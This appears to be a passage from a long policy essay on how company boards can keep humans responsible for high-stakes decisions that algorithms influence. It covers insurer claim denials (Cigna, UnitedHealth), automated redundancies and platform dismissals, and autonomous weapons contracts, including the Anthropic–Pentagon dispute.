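From the 101st patient onwards, a physician can correct a bad prescription only after it has been issued. That is tolerable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and pass when the patient stops using them.

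If a physician finds no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. (Statisticians divide three by the number of cases to get this upper limit, at 95% confidence.) After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit is 0.6%. For a blood thinner, that rate would mean 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients, so the same schedule would be reckless.

The pilot's main strength is that the state and the company agreed beforehand when physician approval would end, so human review can't disappear unnoticed through a series of software updates. A board copying it should make each step depend on results, such as how many prescriptions the physician had to change, as well as on volume. It should also decide what would restore full approval. A new version of the model is an obvious trigger, since the first 500 patients were treated using an earlier version.

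### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

Health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use software to review requests but bars the software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law still allows software to approve care by itself.

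Laws in other states differ slightly. By Khan's account, a 2025 Texas law bans algorithms from refusing health benefits, while a 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny them. A physician in Washington can therefore start from the algorithm's proposed refusal, which makes it easier to agree. Khan warns that under some weaker bills even a cursory human review can become an "escape clause".

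These laws may not help the teacher if she has Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, because federal standards for those plans override nearly all state law. But the federal standards do require a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal of cover on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

The federal government has extended AI screening to traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR, announced in 2025 for a January 2026 start in six states. Technology companies use AI to check requests for selected treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the company that employs the clinician earns a share of the spending averted by refusals.

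### Cigna and the 1.2-second refusal

Many states already required a doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds when the insurer Cigna built a system called PxDx. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system, using internal records and interviews with former staff. An algorithm compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

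Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for those two months. If the account is right, the doctors were *rubber-stamping*, meaning approving recommendations without examining them. A list of permitted combinations was enough to produce those recommendations, without advanced AI.

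Cigna wanted the system because of the cost of refusing claims. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay small ones. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, a saving that was worthwhile only if each refusal cost almost nothing. The requirement that a doctor review refusals had protected patients partly because review was expensive. Batch signing removed that protection, although doctors still signed the refusals.

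Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did was a physician. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though the patient could hardly have proved one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

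Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody goes without care. This differs from refusing care in advance, but patients whose claims are denied still get the bill.

Customers sued in California, alleging that Cigna's policies falsely promised decisions by a medical director. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna got part of the case dismissed. The rest was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. That month, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

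### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is about the teacher's third decision, how long an insurer pays for rehabilitation. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that his insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive and a prominent critic of the industry.

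The tool in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how much care the patient will need. UnitedHealth Group gives its account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

| Question | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth replies | The court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses cover? | The tool, in place of physicians | Only physicians, without relying on the tool | Nothing yet |
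| How do other staff use the estimate? | They must follow it or risk dismissal | They use it to plan discharges and help schedule reviews | Nothing yet |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and the court can consider whether the company did what it said. Judges must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are. But it should interest any board whose company tells customers that a person decides, because those customers may be able to sue if that is false.

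In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether its nH Predict tool was designed to replace physicians' decisions, along with its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs it. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, but naviHealth also took over the reviews, so the rise can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

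A trial is some way off. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and told the parties to propose new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, generally blocks damages claims that would call into question prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs say customers overpaid for a review by clinicians that they didn't get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

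News reports often give nH Predict a "90% error rate", a figure that comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. Potter notes that, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those with strong cases were probably the most likely to do so. The error rate among everyone else is unknown. Potter also reports that all Medicare Advantage insurers together issued 3.2 million refusals in 2023. About 12% were appealed, and more than 80% of those were overturned. If only one in ten of the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals was wrong, 280,000 wrongful refusals were never reviewed.

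By UnitedHealth's account, its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one, and they send doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. This is close to what SB 1120 requires. Even if the account is entirely accurate, the tool's estimate could still influence the outcome, because it helps determine when a coordinator reviews a patient, and only patients who are reviewed can be refused. Potter also cites internal documents showing a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the estimate. Coordinators working to such a target would send physicians the patients who had outstayed the estimate, even if the physicians never saw it. An insurer's directors therefore need to know how cases reach the physicians, how many each physician handles and what the coordinators' bonuses depend on.

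Boards should also decide who bears the consequences of delay. In an emergency department, a slow human decision harms the patient. An insurer can avoid that harm by continuing to pay for the teacher's rehabilitation until a physician has examined her case and refused cover. The insurer would pay for some unnecessary days, but it could reduce them by hiring more physicians.

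## Mass redundancies and dismissals

An employer can keep paying staff until a person has decided whether to dismiss them, so cost and consistency are better reasons than speed for automating redundancies and dismissals.

A redundancy happens when an employer no longer needs the work done, whereas a dismissal for misconduct or poor performance rests on an accusation against the employee. A driver accused of fraud can disprove the accusation, but someone who ranks 210th when the company is keeping 200 people may have no accusation to disprove.

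### Five decisions in one programme

A redundancy programme involves at least five decisions. The board doesn't have to make them all, but it should know who does.

| Decision | Who should make it | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cut jobs | The board | Forecasts of sales and losses |
| How many | The board, on management's proposal | The cost of cuts of different sizes |
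| Which sites or roles | The board for sites, management for roles | Comparisons between sites |
| Which people | Managers, using criteria they have published | Skill and productivity scores |
| How to tell them | Managers, in conversation | Letters and scheduling |

Software can influence the first decision without making it. Spanish law lets an employer dismiss people because of expected as well as actual losses. In *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla*, Beltran de Heredia Ruiz argues that an algorithm's forecast could help justify a dismissal on the basis of expected losses, but doubts that a court would accept a forecast from a model nobody can explain.

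If a company uses monitoring data to choose whom to make redundant, whoever decided what to measure has already helped make that choice, possibly long before anyone planned redundancies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, describes products that already rank employees. One, WorkTime, monitors office workers' computer activity and scores their productivity and distraction. Another, Perceptryx, flags groups or locations that it rates as likely to unionise. Monitoring data can also be wrong. The committee cites delivery-van cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them.

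### Four plants that nobody chose

GRC Report's *When AI Chooses* gives a hypothetical example, set in 2036, of how a board can give away the third decision without noticing. A manufacturer needs to cut capacity by 15%, and the directors approve the restructuring and its financial limits. For years, the company's planning system has had authority to choose between operating alternatives within such limits. It compares dozens of configurations, taking into account transport costs, the effects on employees and communities, and the likely public reaction. It then picks four plants to close, with the loss of 8,000 jobs, and managers carry out the closures.

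Nothing malfunctions, and everyone acts within their authority. But if a mayor asks why the company picked this town, no one can answer as the person who made the choice. The directors chose the 15% figure and the managers worked from the system's list, so the system picked the town. *When AI Chooses* is mainly about whether the public would accept this, but the problem would exist even if nobody complained.

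The directors might reply that they chose the plants indirectly by approving the criteria, but a hypothetical example shows why that answer is weak. Suppose two plans both cut capacity by 15%, and the system compares them by subtracting a fixed sum for every job lost from each plan's yearly saving.

| Plan | Jobs lost | Yearly saving | Result at $10,000 a job | Result at $20,000 a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
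| Close four plants | 8,000 | $410 million | $330 million | $250 million |
| Close two plants and shrink five | 6,500 | $385 million | $320 million | $255 million |

The system closes four plants if each job is valued at $10,000, but only two if each is valued at $20,000. The result changes at about $16,700. An analyst may have entered the value years earlier to compare shift patterns, without knowing it would be used to decide factory closures. Even if the directors had set the value themselves, they would not have known which towns it would affect.

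A better reservation would give directors the decision about each site. Vertu Motors' rule, which sends any dealership closure to the board, would have caught this plan. Moonpig's clause on large-scale redundancies might not have, since the directors could think they had satisfied it by approving the 15%. The manufacturer's entry could read:

The board decides which sites close. Management presents at least two plans, including one that cuts fewer jobs, and shows how the choice between them depends on the value placed on a job. For each threatened site, an executive who knows it presents the case for keeping it open. No closure is final until consultation has ended and the board has considered the response.

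This would take more of the directors' time and allow them to decide badly. They might spare the plant near head office, or the one whose manager is friends with the chief executive. The system's comparison is useful because a board that departs from it can record why. Directors who approve the system's list after ten minutes' discussion would be rubber-stamping it, however well the company had drafted the clause.

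### Consultation needs someone who can change the plan

The last sentence of that entry also reflects a legal duty in Europe. The EU's 1998 collective redundancies directive lets countries choose between two sets of thresholds, one of which covers an employer that plans at least 30 redundancies within 30 days at a site with 300 or more workers. A covered employer must consult the workers' representatives in good time and with a view to reaching an agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid redundancies, reduce their number and soften their effects. The employer must also give its reasons and its proposed criteria for selecting people in writing.

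These duties make sense only if someone on the employer's side can still change the plan. In *Junk v Kühnel* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer may give notice of dismissal only after consulting. In a 2009 case about a Fujitsu Siemens computer factory in Finland, the Court added that consultation comes too late once the employer has made a decision that forces it to cut jobs, because the two sides can no longer usefully discuss alternatives.

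Suppose the workers at one of the four plants offer to accept shorter hours if the plant stays open. The planning system could work out how much the offer would save within minutes, which might well improve the talks. But the offer will probably save less than the original plan, so somebody must have the authority to accept a smaller saving, and a manager whose only job is to carry out the system's list does not have it.

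The directive also bars an employer from using as a defence its parent company's failure to supply the necessary information. A court would probably also reject the defence that the employer could not explain why its software had picked the plant.

British tribunals look at the redundancy process as a whole, according to Macfarlanes' *HR briefing December 2023* (2023). An appeal can correct an earlier failing, so a person hearing one may be able to put right an unfair selection, though this is little help once the plant has closed.

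Courts may also examine the reason for the cuts. In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas refused to accept cost savings alone as grounds for replacing an employee with a bot that could work 392 hours a month. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz thinks this stricter approach goes beyond the Spanish statute and finds that most courts have treated automation like any other cause of redundancy. In 2025, for instance, a Spanish court upheld a redundancy at a translation company whose customers had begun using AI themselves.

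### When a platform closes a worker's account

Drivers and couriers who get work through an app can lose that work when the company closes their account, often without speaking to a manager. Two sets of court rulings in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, show how much human involvement the GDPR requires in these cases.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that two members of a specialist risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as a human decision in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what they had contributed to the decisions.

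The rulings on Ola, another ride-hailing company, dealt with pay as well as access to work. The District Court found that Ola had made automated decisions by deducting money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. A company can therefore breach Article 22 of the GDPR without dismissing anybody. The Court of Appeal also required Ola to explain more about how it scored drivers' fraud risk.

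Beltran de Heredia Ruiz argues that Article 22 should apply only if the person carrying out the order has no power to block it. On this view, an employer who relies entirely on information from a machine still makes a decision, just as someone who relies on a spreadsheet or an adviser does. Uber's reviewers would probably have passed this test, since either of them could apparently refuse. But the test can be met even if no one uses that power. The Court of Appeal's approach is harder to satisfy and safer for a board to plan around.

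Article 22 covers ordinary employees too. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz argues that its exception for contracts could in principle allow an automated dismissal, because a dismissal ends a contract. But the employer would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and the exception's safeguards would still apply. Consent would rarely be valid, since employees are in too weak a position to refuse.

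The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is stricter. As Beltran de Heredia Ruiz quotes it, Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account. It also covers any other decision that causes equivalent harm, which might include leaving an account open but sending it no work. Because a person must make the original decision, offering an appeal afterwards is not enough.

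Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several were running late:

- In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027.
- The German government was still drafting its law in May, according to Angene (2026), in *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*. It did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.
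- Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*.

The directive would not have protected the 8,000 factory workers, because they don't work through a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament sent the Commission recommendations on algorithmic management in all workplaces, but these are not yet law.

### California's corroboration rule

California's first attempt at a general rule, the 2025 bill SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying he shared its author's concerns but found the proposed rules overly broad.

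Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which works as follows:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
2. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision.
3. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
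4. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

The second step is the weak point because the final text allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. In June, the bill still required an independent investigation and protected contractors as well as employees.

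In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors", as SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, a supervisor could apparently confirm a low productivity score by looking at the log behind it. That check would reveal an arithmetic error, but not a faulty scanner or a week that the employee had spent training a new colleague.

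Corroboration also works better for misconduct than for redundancy. A reviewer can check whether someone missed three shifts. But if software ranks 300 people and the company dismisses the lowest 100, every score may be accurate even though the company picked poor criteria. The law applies to a "termination decision" but doesn't mention layoffs, so it is unclear how courts will apply it to them.

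The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the authorities can also seek punitive damages. Employers may worry more about the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. To do that, it will need a record of what the reviewer looked at.

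Employers in California already had to give advance notice of many mass layoffs, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that they didn't have to disclose that AI was the cause. Under a second law, SB 951, they will now have to include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law makes the first of the five decisions more visible, but it doesn't require a person to make any of the others.

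### Selecting people and telling them

In 2020 the cosmetics company Estée Lauder told three make-up artists in the UK to reapply for their jobs through a video interview, which software from the recruitment company HireVue assessed. All three lost their jobs. City A.M.'s *Estée Lauder settles with former staff over algorithm redundancies* reports that they told the BBC nobody had explained why they had failed, and that one had assumed a person would mark the recording. Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* reported in March 2022 that the company had settled out of court.

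Estée Lauder described a much smaller role for the software, saying that the AI assessment made up only 1% of the decision and that people did the rest, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022). If that means one point out of a hundred, the interview could change the result only for candidates who were otherwise within a point of each other. Someone could still lose their job that way in a close ranking. Even if the software's share was that small, the company should still explain how people made the rest of the decision. The case settled, so no court tested either account.

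At the Australian bank ANZ, automation went wrong at the last of the five decisions. In August 2025, automated emails asked more than 100 senior bankers to return their laptops before anyone had told them they were losing their jobs. The Irish Times' *Bankers learn they are fired via accidental email* (2025) reports that ANZ confirmed the job losses in an online call later that day, apologised and offered counselling. The chief executive, Nuno Matos, called the episode "indefensible and deeply disappointing", according to The Star's *ANZ CEO says firing of staff by automated email was 'indefensible'* (2025).

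The reports don't suggest that software chose the bankers, so reserving the selection for people would not have helped them. They would have benefited from a simpler control that blocked every automated message about leaving, including those from IT and payroll, until a manager had recorded a conversation with the employee. Half an hour with each of the 8,000 factory workers would take 4,000 hours, or 20 hours for each of 200 managers.

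### Managers or scores

The best practical reason to have a manager choose who is dismissed is local knowledge. A manager may know that a machine operator's output fell because she was training two apprentices, or that she is the only person who can repair an old press. The operator can also ask the manager for reasons and dispute them. Many people would add that someone with the power to end a colleague's employment ought to face that colleague. This is a good reason to tell the employee in person rather than by email, though it doesn't prove that the manager will choose well.

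Managers also know facts that should not count, such as who complained about unpaid overtime and who is about to take parental leave. A formula can leave these out. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz objects that people worry about errors in algorithms while accepting biased and inconsistent human sources without question.

In 2018 the Spanish Supreme Court considered a collective redundancy in which the employer had used an application called Skill Matrix to score workers' skills. Versatility counted for 40% of the score, the number of operations a worker could perform for 40% and certificates for 20%. The Court found it hard to see how such criteria could discriminate against union members.

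A formula this simple is also easy to challenge. Suppose the operator scores 50 out of 100 for versatility, 80 for operations and 20 for certificates. Her total is 56, and the company is keeping everyone who scores at least 60. She notices that the company's records omit two of her certificates. Adding them raises her certificate score to 60 and her total to 64, so she keeps her job. She would have found it much harder to dispute a manager's impression that she lacked commitment, or an opaque model's prediction that she would soon resign.

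But the Court was considering union discrimination, so its ruling doesn't show that the criteria were fair in every other way. If the company holds its certificate courses in the evening, the criteria may favour people without young children. Macfarlanes notes that in Britain a scoring system doesn't by itself make a redundancy process fair. People still have to choose the criteria and answer for them.

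For redundancies, the evidence supports using simple scores that employees can see and correct, with a manager making the final decision about each person. Before dismissing someone for misconduct, the decision-maker should also hear the employee's side and look for evidence beyond the system's own data, even where the law doesn't require it.

If the number of jobs is fixed, a manager who keeps the operator despite a score of 56 has to dismiss somebody who scored higher. A loan officer who overrides a score doesn't usually face this difficulty. The manager should have to write down a reason that the company would be willing to show the person dismissed instead. Someone outside the department should compare all the overrides, because a manager who always keeps friends can give a plausible reason each time.

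## Use of force

Someone who loses a job because of a bad score can appeal and may be reinstated, but an inquiry into a mistaken air strike can only establish what went wrong. People therefore have to be involved before a strike, either by setting the rule or by deciding the individual case. The company that built the weapon is seldom present when individual cases are decided.

### Which boards face the question

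Boards face decisions about the use of force at arms makers, AI developers that sell to armed forces or police, and makers of drones and robots that a customer could arm. These companies supply equipment that somebody else uses. A private security firm's own guards may shoot, so its board can require that a guard make every decision to use force.

Suppose a company makes small reconnaissance drones. An army wants a version that carries explosives and can attack tanks even when jamming cuts the radio link to its operator.

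| Decision | Who makes it | What the drone maker's board can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell | The board, within export law | Refuse the order or the customer |
| What limits to set | The company and the army, in negotiation | Ban some uses in the contract, or build a drone that can't perform them |
| Whether to strike | The army's commander or operator, or the drone itself | Usually nothing |

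The most important limit concerns what an armed drone does when it loses its link to the operator. It could fly home, attack only a tank that the operator had already picked, or search for a tank on its own. Engineers choose among these options long before any battle, and only the third leaves the choice of target to software. If the company builds that function and forbids its use in the contract, it has to trust the army to comply. If the company leaves the function out, the army would have to modify the drone to get it.

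### The American rule

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force (U.S. Department of Defense). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

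The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. An official told Breaking Defense that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgement varies, and that people can exercise judgement over how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it manually. So a commander who sends a drone into a valley that holds only enemy tanks might comply, even if the drone chooses which tank to attack.

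Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive's wording as ambiguous. The firmer requirements are procedural. The armed forces must test these weapons rigorously, and senior officials must approve most of the autonomous ones before development and again before use.

The directive binds the department, not the company, so a supplier's board can't treat it as its own limit. The directive also doesn't cover mines or autonomous cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that it allows sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapons. Its wording could change too. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,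 Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects the operator can't predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC would let armies use other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and duration.

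Under these rules, a drone that searched for soldiers would be illegal. One that searched for tanks might be legal if its user could predict what it would attack. The ICRC's main worry is that users often can't predict this. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that they probably won't know whom or what the weapon will hit, when, or where.

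Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft text calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reports. By 2025, 39 countries considered the draft developed enough to start negotiating a treaty, and the ICRC (2025) agreed. But the convention's members decide by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

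The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. But a board that wants a specific international rule on autonomous weapons before setting its own limits will have to wait until at least 2028.

### Google drops its pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

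Google's new principles promise appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. An employee could check the old pledge not to build weapons by asking whether Google was building one, but it is much harder to show that oversight isn't "appropriate". Google has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

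A company can lawfully go back on such a pledge. If directors want the pledge to survive a change of management or a large contract, they can make any change to it a matter reserved to the board and commit to publishing their reasons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how those two bans led to a public dispute:

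- In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.
- On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.
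- On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A month later, Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington over a designation under another statute. The court found "ample support" for the designation, with one of the three judges dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. The Pentagon had planned to move all its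 classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026) objects on more practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces face uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses.

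That objection is strongest against a supplier that might withdraw its software during an operation, and weaker against two bans that were in the terms from the start, because a commander could plan around them. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The most useful finding for other boards in the California case is that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits might have influenced the Pentagon, but they did not give Anthropic final authority over any use of Claude.

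### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract only bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which may not amount to control over each strike, so the contract could allow some uses that the red line appears to forbid.

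OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes can't loosen its limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't have this effect under American contract law. A drone maker could avoid the problem by stating the required human action in the contract itself, such as an operator selecting each target.

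OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. It won't install the models on devices such as drones. These controls give more protection than a clause alone because the company can watch for some misuse and intervene. But an army could still use a model in the cloud to choose targets for a drone to attack later, and OpenAI's filters would have to detect that use.

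In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several suppliers for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks, DW reports. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Her office complains in the letter that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about the limits in these contracts.

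Some older contracts are public, with heavy redactions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting and automated decision-making, and the Pentagon expected them to influence how it used the technology. A supplier's engineers may therefore help shape a targeting system even if they never approve a strike. The supplier's board should know what the engineers are building as well as what the contract permits.

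### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, by then a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had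 not released its findings by 26 November.

Without those findings, nobody outside the investigation can say whether software or a person first proposed the target, what evidence the person approving it saw, or how long they spent on it. The pace of the strikes isn't enough to tell. Even at a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, approvers could have had time for more than a rubber stamp. If 50 people shared the work, each would have had more than an hour per target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier.

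Even if a person made the final decision, that might not have protected the school. If the reviewer saw only a file describing the building's former use, they could read it carefully and still approve the strike. A photograph taken that morning would help more than another hour with the same file. California's rule on dismissals has the same weakness, because it lets a reviewer confirm a system's output using the data that produced it.

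A supplier could, without approving any strikes itself, make its software show the date of the newest evidence for each target and block approval if that evidence is more than a few days old. Its contract could also require the armed forces to share enough information after a strike for the company to find out whether its product contributed to any mistake.

### Who answers for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

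1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a fully autonomous weapon aren't responsible if they disclosed its limits and couldn't have predicted its choice.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the weapon really chose the target.
4. The weapon can't be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the death, and using the weapon is wrong.

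This is the *responsibility gap*. Engin and colleagues similarly argue that authority must ultimately rest with someone others can punish, but Sparrow's argument concerns the ethics of killing and does not depend on democracy.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander for a choice the weapon made. But a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle is risking other people's lives, and courts hold people responsible for reckless risks even when they couldn't predict who would be hurt. Sparrow's view is more persuasive when the risk was small and the commander had taken every reasonable precaution, but the death may then be an accident of the kind soldiers also cause with ordinary weapons.

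In practice, companies and armies can create a gap in responsibility. The drone maker might disclaim liability for its customer's decisions while the army blames the software. The board can make the sale conditional on the army naming an officer who is responsible for each mission. It should also make one of its own executives responsible for how the drone recognises tanks.

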